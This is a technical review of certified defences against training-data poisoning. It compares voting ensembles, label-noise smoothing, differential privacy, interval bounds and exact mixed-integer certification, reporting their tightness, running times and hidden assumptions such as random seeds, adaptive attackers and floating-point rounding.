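The solver then maximises the number of test predictions that change when the attacker controls the votes of all the models reached. For ordinary bagging, the program needs a variable for each training example instead of each model. Random sampling also puts some examples into many samples. On bank marketing records, with 20 models each trained on 5% of the data, two altered examples were enough to reduce the certificate to zero. When Chen and colleagues chose the samples with hash functions, which limit how many models an example can reach, 9,209 of 10,000 predictions remained certified against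 the same number of altered examples.

Certifying predictions jointly can tighten the bound considerably. On electricity price data with 20 models, certifying each prediction separately gave an upper bound of 142 changed predictions out of 10,000 for an attacker who reached one model. The exact joint maximum was 85, which the solver found in less than two minutes.

Image tasks with ten classes took too long to solve, so Chen and colleagues relaxed the problem. They split the test set into groups, solved each group exactly and added up the results. The total is an upper bound because the attacker can choose a different attack for each group. Groups of one reproduce the certificates for single predictions, and larger groups give tighter bounds but take exponentially longer to solve. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, an attack budget of 15% of the models and a time limit of two seconds per test image,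 the certificates for single predictions allowed up to 3,933 changed predictions. The solver ran out of time on the full program and lowered that bound only to 3,796, while splitting the test set lowered it to 3,314.

Chen and colleagues argue that the joint problem is NP-hard because it can be written as an integer program, but easy problems can be written that way too. The joint problem may still be NP-hard, and the solver's difficulties with images are consistent with that.

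### Noise on the training labels

Randomised smoothing limits each example's influence by adding noise. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues applied it to training labels in 2020. Their classifier returns the label a model would predict most often if the developer randomly flipped each training label with a fixed probability q before training.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, q is 0.4, and models trained on such noisy labels predict A for some input 95% of the time. An attacker who flips a label changes the chance that it ends up with a given value from 0.4 to 0.6, or the reverse. Each flip therefore makes any outcome of training at most 1.5 times as likely. After five flips, the chance of B is at most 5% × 1.5⁵ = 38%, so A keeps its majority. With six flips the bound rises to 57%, so this argument certifies the prediction against at most five flips.

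A more careful calculation certifies 17 flips. The full factor of 1.5⁶ applies only to cases where all six altered labels end up in the attacker's favour. On clean data these cases have a probability of 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, so most of B's 5% must come from cases where the noise favours the attacker less, and the probability of those cases grows by smaller factors. Adding up cases, starting with those most favourable to the attacker, until their probability on clean data reaches 5% gives the largest chance of B that any learner could produce. It is 49.9% after 17 flips and 52.5% after 18.

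Estimating the 95% by training many models would make the certificate probabilistic. According to Levine and Feizi, Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the effect of the noise directly, so their certificates hold with certainty and they train only one model. The classifiers can still use complex features, which a separate network can learn from the images without labels.

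The noise reduces accuracy. On MNIST with ten classes, the smoothed classifier was right less than 60% of the time on clean data, and it could not certify most images against 200 flips. On CIFAR-10, half of the images had certificates for 175 flips. Levine and Feizi's voting method did better on both datasets.

Weber and colleagues added noise to features instead. Levine and Feizi report that on MNIST-1-7 the largest certificate from this method allowed a total change equivalent to two pixels across all 13,007 training images.

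### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the outcome of a computation. A random training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(training on A gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on B gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the size of a feature shift. Sosnin and colleagues describe δ as a small probability of failure. The first argument for label noise used a special case of differential privacy, with e^ε = 1.5, δ = 0 and protection for labels only.

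Differential privacy was meant to protect the people in the data, but it also limits the effect of poisoning. Let S be the set of models that misclassify a certain input. If δ = 0, an attacker who replaces n examples can raise the probability of S by a factor of at most e^(nε). Suppose ε is 0.5 and clean training produces a model that misclassifies the input 2% of the time. Replacing one example can raise this to at most 3.3%, and replacing five can raise it to at most 24.4%. With eight, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. A positive δ adds a term that also grows with n.

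This guarantee is weaker than the one from a vote. It limits the chance that training produces a bad model, but the developer trains once and may get one. A vote certificate instead guarantees the prediction of the particular models the developer has trained. Private training also usually reduces accuracy, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason to prefer bagging.

The bound also tends to be loose, because ε must hold for every pair of neighbouring training sets, not just those close to the developer's own. Sosnin and colleagues cite audits in which real attackers learned less than the guarantees allow. Their 2025 work narrows this gap for systems that add noise to each prediction instead of to training. They use the box around the reachable parameters to prove that a given model's predictions are more stable than the general theory assumes, so the system can add less noise.

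### Two meanings of "tight"

Chen and colleagues' certificates are tight, as they claim, under the assumption that an attacker who alters one example in a sample fully controls the model trained on it. This is true for a sufficiently fragile learner, so proving a better bound requires some fact about the learner. The certificate of 17 flips in the smoothing example is tight in the same sense, because some learner that predicts A 95% of the time under noise changes its answer after 18 flips.

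A bound can be tight in this sense and still lie far above J* for the learner that the developer uses. Suppose a developer trains three copies of the one-step, four-point classifier, each on its own four points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and takes a majority vote. The attacker can only flip labels, and the developer assigns the points to the three parts in advance. All three models agree on every test point, so the vote certificate guarantees the result against one flip. But each model withstands any single flip and fails only when both of its outer labels change. The attacker must break two models to change the vote, which takes four flips, so the vote withstands any three flips while the certificate guarantees only one.

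*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. The conjecture is that if accurate prediction requires at least m clean examples, no learner can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. A developer with the most data-efficient learner can split the training set into N/m parts of m examples each and train a model on each part. If the models agree, their vote withstands about N/(2m) insertions. If the conjecture holds, no other defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor. The conjecture does not establish how far the certificate for a particular vote lies from the true worst case for that vote.

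These methods also change what the developer deploys. A vote of 50 models has its own J*, and its certificate does not cover a single model trained on all the data, which may be more accurate and more fragile. The same applies to label noise and private training. Sosnin and colleagues contrast these methods with their own, which takes the model and training procedure as given, although it too needs clipped gradients for substitution attacks.

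Parameter bounds and voting can be combined, as Sosnin and colleagues suggest. If a parameter bound proves that a model withstands r alterations to its own part of the training data, the attacker must make at least r + 1 alterations there to change its vote. The developer can then add up these minimums, smallest first, until enough votes have changed to reverse the result. In the vote of three small classifiers, the attacker needs two flips to change each vote and must change two votes. Reversing the result therefore takes four flips, so this calculation gives the exact answer that the vote withstands three. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended exact certification against label flips from single wide networks to partition votes.

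## Tightness and running time on the same problems

Published certificates usually concern different models, datasets and attacks, so they can't be used to compare the methods' tightness or speed. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues ran five methods, from intervals to the exact program, on one problem small enough to check by retraining.

### A problem with a known answer

The problem is the ten-parameter half-moons classifier mentioned earlier, with 128 training examples and an attacker who can flip one label. Training uses the hinge loss and a learning rate of 5, and makes seven passes over the data in batches of 64, or 14 updates. Retraining with each of the 128 possible flips gives the exact range of every parameter. This takes about 4 million arithmetic operations, a fraction of a second on a laptop, so the problem is useful only for testing the methods.

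Each method produced a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. The table gives the sum of the widths of the ten resulting intervals and the total running time.

| Method | What it gives up | Total width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Most connections between quantities | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear program | Whole-number variables, exact products | 207.7 | 157 |
| Quadratic program | Whole-number variables | 201.9 | 33,157 |
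| Mixed-integer linear program | Exact products | 16.6 | 9,020 |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | Nothing | 15.3 | 3,240 |

Every method except intervals covers the whole run with 20 programs, one for the lowest and one for the highest value of each parameter. The solver had a limit of one hour per program. In the last row, all 20 together took less than an hour, so none reached the limit, and 15.3 is the true total width up to the solver's tolerance. The retrained models confirm this. The intervals' total width is 22 times the true one.

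Almost all the tightness comes from the whole-number variables. Without them, the width rises from 15.3 to 201.9, because the attacker can flip fractions of several labels and examples can contribute fractions of their gradients. Replacing exact products with McCormick envelopes raises the width only to 16.6. In theory it should not rise at all, because every product in this program includes a binary variable. The one-hour time limit probably caused the increase, since an unfinished program leaves a looser bound and up to two programs could have used their full hour in 9,020 seconds.

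The quadratic program without whole-number variables performed worst, taking ten times as long as the exact program and giving a result 13 times as wide. A relaxation can be harder to solve than the original problem. Here, allowing fractional labels makes a label times a model output a product of two continuous unknowns, which the solver can pin down only by repeatedly splitting their ranges.

### Why shorter windows took longer

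Splitting the run into windows is supposed to save work because each program then covers fewer updates, but every window needs its own 20 programs. The next table shows the exact program with different window lengths.

| Updates per window | Programs | Total width | Seconds | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 198.5 | 290 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 79.0 | 54,192 | 542 |
| 5 | 60 | 52.2 | 54,634 | 911 |
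| 7 | 40 | 65.1 | 67,847 | 1,696 |
| 14 (full run) | 20 | 15.3 | 3,240 | 162 |

Windows of three updates took 15 hours, compared with 54 minutes for the full run, and the result was five times as wide.

The starting point explains most of the extra time. The full run starts from known parameters, so fixing which label is flipped determines every output, loss and later parameter. That leaves at most 129 cases, including the clean data. Every window after the first starts from a box of possible parameters, so infinitely many starting points remain even after the flip is fixed. These starting parameters determine which of the 64 examples in each batch have zero loss, and the solver may have to work through many combinations of zero and nonzero losses over three, five or seven updates. A single update from a box involves only one batch, and the solver finishes each of those programs in about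 a second.

The results are wider partly because the budget resets in each window. With three updates per window, the attacker gets five flips instead of one.

The time limit also widened the results. For windows of three updates, the mixed-integer linear program gave a width of 78.2, slightly less than the 79.0 from the exact program. A relaxation cannot give a narrower result than the exact program if the solver finishes both, so the solver must have stopped early on some programs. Early stopping probably also explains why windows of seven updates gave a wider result than windows of five. Even if the first seven-update window took as long as the whole exact run, the 20 programs in the second window would have averaged over 3,200 seconds each, close to the limit of 3,600.

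The full run may be this fast only because the budget is one flip. With five flips, the attacker could choose from more than 264 million training sets, so the solver would have many more cases to work through.

### Exact limits, but not exact predictions

These exact limits still certified slightly too few predictions because the box they form includes models that training cannot produce. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, but training can produce only 129 models, so at least 895 corners are unreachable. For any input, the lowest output in the box occurs at the corner where each parameter takes whichever limit lowers the output. To reach that corner, a single flip would have to push all ten parameters to those limits at once.

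A developer can avoid this gap by using the solver to find the lowest output on a particular test input instead of the lowest value of a parameter. This takes one program per input, and each is probably about as hard to solve as one of the 20 programs for the box. The box therefore saves time only when there are more than about 20 inputs to check.

### Exact updates against intervals on small networks

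Networks with a hidden layer are too large for the full program, but MIBP-Cert handles small ones by solving each update exactly. Lorenz and colleagues compared it with FullCert and Abstract Gradient Training, two methods based mainly on intervals, against an attacker who could shift every feature of every training example. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Largest shift | FullCert | Abstract Gradient Training | MIBP-Cert |
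|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 88 | – | 100 |
| Iris, two classes | 0.2 | 76 | – | 92 |
| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20 | – | 40 |
| Iris, three classes | 0.01 | 68 | – | 72 |
| Iris, three classes | 0.02 | 64 | – | 68 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.001 | 83 | – | 94 |
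| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 38 | – | 51 |

Two-Moons is another version of the half-moons data, and Breast Cancer has 30 measurements for each of 369 training cases. The Iris test sets have only 25 flowers, so each four-point gain with three classes amounts to one flower. The 11-point gain on Breast Cancer is more convincing because it represents 11 of 100 test cases, at a shift where the simpler method still works fairly well.

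At the smallest shift on Two-Moons, MIBP-Cert took 19 seconds per pass over the data and Abstract Gradient Training took 0.04 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy. MIBP-Cert's accuracy was slightly lower, but this does not mean that its bounds were looser, because the comparison did not use identical training runs. On the same run, an exact update can never give a wider box than intervals do. Lorenz and colleagues copied FullCert's results from the earlier paper and trained new models for Abstract Gradient Training, without the polynomial features or the wider gap between classes that Sosnin and colleagues had used.

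Lorenz and colleagues also argue that MIBP-Cert is more stable, because its results varied less between random seeds. At the largest shift, they report a standard deviation of 0.06 for MIBP-Cert and 11.2 for FullCert. These numbers are probably in different units. The test set has 200 examples, each worth half a percentage point, so a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points would require almost every run to give the same result. If 0.06 is a fraction, it equals 6 percentage points, which is still less than FullCert's 11.2. But MIBP-Cert would then have varied more than FullCert at the two smaller shifts, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points at both, compared with FullCert's 3.6 and 4.4.

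Exact updates take much longer as the network grows. At a shift of 0.01, the first pass took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. That is 37 times as long for 5.6 times as many parameters, although Lorenz and colleagues write that training time roughly corresponds to the number of parameters.

Batch size and shift size matter even more in combination. Lorenz and colleagues counted the branches the solver explored in the first two updates.

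| Batch size | Shift of 0.01 | Shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

The larger shift alone multiplies the count by 9, and the larger batch alone multiplies it by 29. If these effects multiplied together, the last figure would be about 1,000 instead of 174,552. Lorenz and colleagues consider the counts tractable because they are far below the theoretical maximum. But the counts cover only the first two updates, and later updates usually start from wider boxes, which make the programs harder to solve.

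### Voting against intervals on handwritten digits

Sosnin and colleagues also compared intervals with Levine and Feizi's voting method on MNIST, for an attacker who flips labels. They compressed each image to 32 features by principal component analysis, which does not use the labels, so the attacker cannot influence it. They then trained a linear classifier with three updates, each using all 60,000 images.

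The interval bounds took a few seconds to compute. The vote required training 3,000 models at about 0.4 minutes each, or 20 hours in total. It also needed at least 3,000 times as much memory as a single model. The vote gave a stronger guarantee than the intervals in every case tested. The intervals did better than the method that adds noise to labels, but only when the attacker could flip few labels.

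The comparison is between complete systems, so it does not show how loose the intervals are for a given model. Sosnin and colleagues took the results for voting and label noise from the original papers, and each voting model was larger than their linear classifier. The voting models also train independently, so a hundred machines could cut the 20 hours to about 12 minutes. For label flips on MNIST, voting is therefore the better choice for a developer who can choose the learner and has enough computing power. Intervals suit a developer who wants to keep a single model.

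### Whether a stopped solver can be weaker

Sosnin and colleagues claim that a stopped solver never gives a weaker certificate than intervals. In their 2026 paper on exact certification, they extend this claim to all existing incomplete methods under the same threat model, including FullCert and MIBP-Cert.

Taken literally, the claim is false for the four-point classifier from the start of the report. With one flip, interval bounds show that θ stays between 0.4 and 1.2, which certifies zero errors. The program built with those limits first gave a bound of 2.67 errors, because its relaxation allowed the error variable e to be 0.67.

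This is easy to correct because e must be a whole number and cannot exceed 0.67, so it must be 0. Commercial solvers usually make deductions like this before searching. A developer can guarantee the result by fixing every test prediction that intervals have already certified, or by reporting the lower of the two bounds.

The claim also depends on the source of the constants. If they come from intervals, the argument does not cover MIBP-Cert, which computes narrower boxes. On the half-moons problem, the linear program for the full run, which resembles the solver's first relaxation, gave a total width of 207.7, while the exact single updates that MIBP-Cert uses gave 198.5. A solver stopped soon after starting could therefore give looser bounds than MIBP-Cert, unless the developer first ran the exact updates and used their boxes as constants.

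Both methods must also certify the same trained model. Intervals can bound a model trained with cross-entropy, for example, but the solver cannot encode it exactly. The solver also has to finish its first relaxation before it can improve on the limits it was given, which may take too long for a large network.

The experiments in the 2026 paper could not have exposed any of these problems, because incomplete methods certified 0% there and no valid bound can do worse. A useful test would need a task on which intervals already certify a fair share of predictions.

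### Few examples or large batches

Such problems are rare because the two approaches need opposite conditions. The uncertainty that one flipped label adds to a parameter in one update is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. On the small half-moons problem, this ratio is 5/64, or 0.078. Sosnin and colleagues also trained a classifier on 3,000 half-moons points, with all of them in every batch and an initial learning rate of 3. The ratio for that classifier starts at 0.001, so each flip adds far less uncertainty per update.

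With the larger dataset, intervals certified predictions at points far enough from the decision boundary. The bounds were loosest for substitution and tightest when the attacker could only remove examples, because the calculation then uses only the gradients of examples already in the batch.

Extra examples make the problem larger for an exact solver. The small half-moons run needs 896 binary variables for the hinge loss, while ten passes over 3,000 points would need 30,000. The electricity network described earlier has 50 hidden units, so one pass over its dataset of about two million records would need about 100 million binary variables for the hidden units alone.

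Methods that optimise one update at a time can work between these extremes. Sosnin and colleagues applied them to the 3,000 half-moons points, with up to 15 substituted examples, to reduce the noise needed for private predictions. The system adds noise in proportion to

e^(−βm)

where m is the number of substitutions that a prediction provably withstands. At the privacy level they tested, β can be as large as 1/3, so proving that a prediction withstands one more substitution cuts the noise by 28%. A developer gains something from any bound tight enough to raise m, even if it is still far from exact. Near the decision boundary, however, no method improved on the standard amount of noise.

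### Combining cheap and exact methods

Intervals can simplify the program before the solver starts. Suppose an example's margin is known to lie between 1.3 and 2 at some update under every permitted attack. Its hinge loss is then zero, so the developer can fix its binary variable at 0 and drop its gradient from the program. If the margin lies between 0.8 and 2, the variable must remain in the program, but the developer can still use the interval to set its big-M constants. The same applies to hidden-layer ReLUs and the final test predictions.

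Sosnin and colleagues point out that any sound method can supply these constants. A developer could therefore start with intervals, solve single updates exactly where the intervals are too wide, and use the resulting boxes in the full program. On the half-moons problem, the exact single updates took less than five minutes and reduced the total width by 42%. Whether this saves time overall depends on how many variables the narrower limits fix.

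In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues suggest another combination, which uses the solver to compute exact limits on each example's gradient separately, then averages them with the usual interval rules. A batch of 64 examples and a model with ten parameters would need 1,280 programs per update, but each would contain only one example and many could run at once. The method would still lose the connection between a parameter's starting value and its gradient, which exact updates preserve. Sosnin and colleagues leave this method for future work, as Lorenz and colleagues do with a similar plan to use exact bounds selectively and faster approximations elsewhere.

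Exact analysis also combines well with voting, which divides a large dataset into small training sets. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues build on a version of voting that sorts the examples without using their labels and then divides them, so a flipped label cannot move an example to a different training set.

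## What an exact answer still takes for granted

Even an exact value of J* can mislead a developer whose real pipeline, attacker or data differ from those in the program. Upper bounds depend on many, but not all, of the same assumptions.

### One seed and one order

Training normally starts from random parameters and visits the examples in a random order. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) fix both, so each exact certificate applies to one random seed. The interval methods in their *Abstract Gradient Training* also fix both, although the paper notes that they could relax this assumption, which would take more computation and loosen the bounds.

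A developer who deploys the model from the certified run needs to certify only one seed, and may even try twenty seeds and deploy a model that passes. But the certificate does not carry over to a new seed. In the earlier two-batch example, each step moves θ halfway towards the batch's average label. If θ starts at 0, one flipped label leaves it at 0.417 or more, so the prediction at x = 1 stays positive. If θ starts at −2, the minimum falls to −0.083, and the same attack reverses the prediction.

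To cover many seeds at once, the developer can treat the starting parameters as unknown. Over all starts between −1 and 1, the minimum in this example is 0.167, so one program certifies the whole range. Larger programs become much harder to solve this way. In the half-moons experiment, windows that began from a box of possible parameters took far longer than the full run from a known point. Covering every order of the training data is harder still, because there are about 2 × 10⁴⁵ ways to assign the Iris run's 80 examples to the four batches of 20 in a single pass.

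Certifying a random sample of seeds takes less computation than certifying every seed. If 59 randomly chosen seeds all pass, then with 95% confidence at least 95% of all seeds would pass. Raising that share to 99% takes 299 seeds.

All these certificates assume an attacker who knows the seed. An attacker who doesn't know it must choose the alterations before the shuffle. In the two-batch example, a flipped label gives a final θ of 0.417 if it lands in the second batch and 0.583 if it lands in the first. If the developer needs θ to be at least 0.5, an attacker who knows the order always succeeds, while one who doesn't know it succeeds half the time. To compute that second success rate, a program would have to apply the same set of alterations to a separate copy of the training run for each order.

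A fixed order also means that an altered example keeps its original's place in the batches. Ordinary code can violate this when examples are missing. Suppose six examples form two batches of three, and the attacker deletes the first example. Both the exact and the interval formulations assume that the first batch then contains examples 2 and 3, and the second contains 4, 5 and 6. A script that deletes the example before forming the batches would instead put 2, 3 and 4 in the first batch and 5 and 6 in the second, and the certificate does not cover that run.

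### Attackers who react during training

Sosnin and colleagues write that their setting includes attackers who adapt as the model changes during training. This is true if training uses each example once. With the seed, order and clean data fixed, an attacker with full knowledge can simulate the run in advance and learns nothing by watching it. The attacker could therefore make any adaptive changes before training starts, and the program already covers the resulting training set.

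When training makes several passes over the data, the claim fails for some attackers. The program gives each example a single altered version and reuses it in every pass. But if the training software downloads a web page again for each pass, an attacker who controls that page could serve a different version each time.

Suppose a model f(x) = θx starts at θ = 0 and trains on one example at x = 1, with the loss ½(θ − y)² and a learning rate of 1. Each step sets θ to the current label. The attacker can choose any label between −1 and 1 and wants to maximise the total training loss, much as in the Diabetes experiment. If the label is fixed, the loss is at most 0.5 in the first pass and zero afterwards, so the total over four passes is at most 0.5. If the attacker alternates between 1 and −1, the loss is 0.5 in the first pass and 2 in each later one, for a total of 6.5. The exact program would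 return 0.5, which is correct for a stored training set but far too low for an attacker who can change the label between passes.

Adding a separate altered version of each example for every pass would fix this, but would make the program larger. Abstract Gradient Training is looser, but it already covers this stronger attacker because its per-batch budget allows new alterations in every batch.

An attacker gains more from watching the training run when some of the data is unpredictable. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn continuously from new examples, such as user feedback. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who sees the model's current parameters before choosing it. The attacker tries to maximise the average damage over an endless run.

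The bound uses a function λ(θ), which can be thought of as a score for how useful the current parameters are to the attacker. For any choice of λ, the average damage is at most

max over θ and the attacker's example of [damage at θ + expected λ after the next update − λ(θ)]

Over a long run, the changes in λ average to zero, so the bracket's average equals the average damage. The average damage therefore cannot exceed the bracket's maximum. The developer looks for the λ that gives the lowest upper bound.

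Suppose a model estimates the average of a stream of honest values, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. It moves its estimate, θ, halfway towards each new value. The true average is 0, and the damage is the squared error, θ². An attacker supplies one value in ten, on average, and can choose anything between −1 and 1.

| Attacker | Average damage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.333 |
| Best values fixed in advance | 0.340 |
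| Always pushes θ further from 0 | 0.368 |
| Upper bound, using λ(θ) = 1.4θ² | 0.375 |

The attacker who reacts adds about five times as much damage as the one who plans ahead, and the upper bound is only slightly higher than the damage the reacting attacker adds.

Bose and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, and the damage from their attacks never exceeded the certified bound. They also applied the method to a linear model that scores the helpfulness of chatbot answers, using features from a fixed language model. They leave deep networks to future work.

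They also list the 2024 interval method by Sosnin and colleagues among those that cover only static and backdoor attacks, but its per-batch budget includes attackers who react between batches. The interval method requires the actual clean data, while the bound of Bose and colleagues requires only the distribution it comes from. Neither method accounts for honest users who react to the model. For example, if poisoning changes a chatbot's answers, honest feedback on those answers changes too.

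### When the data in hand are already poisoned

A certificate covers alterations to D, the training set the developer has. If the attacker has already acted, D is the poisoned set and the developer does not know the clean one. But if the clean set is in T(D), and the certificate proves that every training set in T(D) gives the same prediction, then the current model predicts what a model trained on the clean set would have predicted. Both exact methods and upper bounds can support this inference.

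Whether T(D) contains the clean set depends on whether the threat model allows the developer to undo the attack.

| What the attacker has already done | Certificate needed around D |
|---|---|
| Flipped up to n labels | Up to n label flips |
| Shifted up to n examples within fixed limits | The same shifts |
| Substituted up to n examples | Up to n substitutions, with a range that includes the originals |
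| Inserted up to n examples | Up to n removals |
| Removed up to n examples | Up to n insertions |

The first three threat models are symmetric, so the same certificate covers past and future attacks. Removal is not symmetric, so a certificate against further removals does not show what the model would have predicted with the missing examples restored. For insertions and removals, the inference also requires the remaining examples to keep their places in the batches.

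If an attacker has already altered some examples in D and may alter more, the budget only needs to cover the larger of the number already altered and the number still to be altered, not their sum. This is because the clean set and the future poisoned set then both lie within T(D), so they give the same prediction as D.

The certificate cannot show that the attacker has made at most n alterations so far. Suppose an attacker has flipped all four labels of the four-point classifier from the start of the report. Training gives θ = −1.2, and every prediction is wrong. Flipping any one label leaves θ at −0.4 or below, so no prediction can change, and an exact certificate for one flip is correct. But the predictions already differ from the clean model's, because the attacker made four changes rather than one.

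If the same attacker also flipped the test labels, the developer would count no errors, and the computed J* for one flip would be 0. Certified accuracy is therefore meaningful only if the test labels are trustworthy. Even with trustworthy labels and a large enough budget, the certificate shows only that the prediction matches the clean model's, which may be wrong.

A solver may also report a repair as an attack. If the attacker has flipped only the two outer labels, θ is −0.4 and all four predictions are wrong. Flipping one of those labels back raises θ to 0.4 and corrects all four. If the objective counts changed predictions, the solver reports this repair as an attack that changes four predictions. The developer therefore has to inspect the examples the solver lists before deciding which version is genuine.

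### Losses, ranges and preprocessing

The exact program can encode squared error and the hinge loss but not cross-entropy, because the slope of cross-entropy contains an exponential. A developer could enclose that slope between straight segments. Suppose the segments stay within 0.01 of the true curve, the features are at most 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step can then add up to 0.001 of error to a parameter, or 0.1 over 100 steps if the errors neither grow nor shrink. The solver's answer becomes an upper bound, and the developer has to retrain the model to check any attack the solver finds.

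Changing the loss changes J*. Suppose θ is 1.2 in the four-point classifier and the attacker plants a point at 10 with the label −1. At the next training step, that point pulls θ down with a strength of about 10 under hinge loss or cross-entropy, but 130 under squared error. We can therefore infer little about a model trained with cross-entropy from a certificate for one trained with squared error.

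Interval methods need only limits on the slope, so they can handle cross-entropy, but the bounds they give are loose. Replacing the intervals with linear bounds may not give a tighter result. Sosnin and colleagues note that linear bounds on softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, may be orders of magnitude looser than the constant limits 0 and 1.

Both approaches need an extra restriction to handle substitution attacks. The exact program assumes that substituted points lie within a bounded range, which holds only if the training software rejects or trims anything outside it. Interval methods require gradient clipping, which also changes J*. If the four-point classifier is trained with each gradient clipped to between −2 and 2, replacing the point at 2 with a point at 10 labelled −1 lowers θ only to 0.4, the same as a label flip, and a point at 10,000 would lower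 it no further.

Preprocessing can also make an attack exceed its assumed budget. Developers often subtract the average of each feature before training. In the four-point example, replacing the point at 2 with one at 10 raises the average from 0 to 2, so the other three points each shift down by 2. Altering one example has therefore changed all four that are used in training. An exact or interval certificate for one alteration after preprocessing does not cover this attack. To cover it, the developer can calculate the average from trusted data or include that calculation in the analysis.

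### Tolerances and rounding

Solvers work with rounded numbers and stop when the gap between the best attack found and the dual bound is small enough. Sosnin and colleagues count a problem as solved when the gap falls to Gurobi's default tolerance. The remaining gap makes little difference when J is the number of test errors, because a valid bound of 9.001 still proves at most 9 errors. If J is a continuous quantity such as training loss, the solver determines J* only to within the gap.

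Tolerances inside the program can matter more. Suppose a solver accepts 0.00001 for a binary variable a that should be 0. The constraint z ≤ 1,000a then allows an inactive unit to output 0.01. Such errors can create false attacks, which the developer can detect by retraining. Other numerical errors can make the solver discard a real attack, and these errors are harder to detect.

To settle ties, the formula for test predictions requires an output of at least 0 for class 1 and at most −c for class 0, where c is a small positive constant. If a real attack leaves any test output between −c and 0, neither condition holds, and the program excludes that attack however much damage it does elsewhere. A sound version would allow either class in this gap, but it could overstate J*.

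Training also rounds its numbers, but the mathematics behind a certificate assumes real arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this mismatch can invalidate supposedly exact guarantees about trained networks. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on Gurobi. For each of 64 test images, they darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched for a permitted alteration that came as close as possible to changing the prediction. Finally, they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to exploit rounding errors.

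Tests of five ways of computing the same network found false guarantees in 82 of 320 cases. One of the five, a fast method for graphics processors, gave false guarantees in 32 of its 64 cases.

Loose bounds gave some protection against false guarantees. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the darkened versions, so it gave no false guarantees for those. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, CROWN gave false guarantees too. They warn that certifying a slightly larger perturbation does not restore the proof, because the numerical error may exceed this safety margin.

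Poisoning certificates may be more vulnerable because training carries each rounding error into later steps. If every step multiplies a small difference in the parameters by 1.1, an error of 0.0000001 grows to 0.0014 after 100 steps, whereas the error soon disappears if every step halves the difference. Different hardware or software can also round differently, so fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical training runs.

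Sosnin and colleagues report no attempt to exploit rounding errors in their exact certificates. The closest evidence comes from the half-moons problem in *Abstract Gradient Training*, where they confirmed the solver's limits by retraining. That is reassuring for a small linear model.

Interval methods can account for rounding fairly easily, by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up and adding an allowance for errors in the training run itself. An exact program could include a small unknown error in each calculation, but its answer would then be only an upper bound, and the solver would also need to round its own bounds safely. Jia and Rinard discuss solvers that use exact fractions, but those solvers' results would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They also propose restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that the verifier and the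 network compute identical values. For poisoning, the training updates would have to stay on the grid too, and the program would need extra whole-number variables to represent each rounding step.
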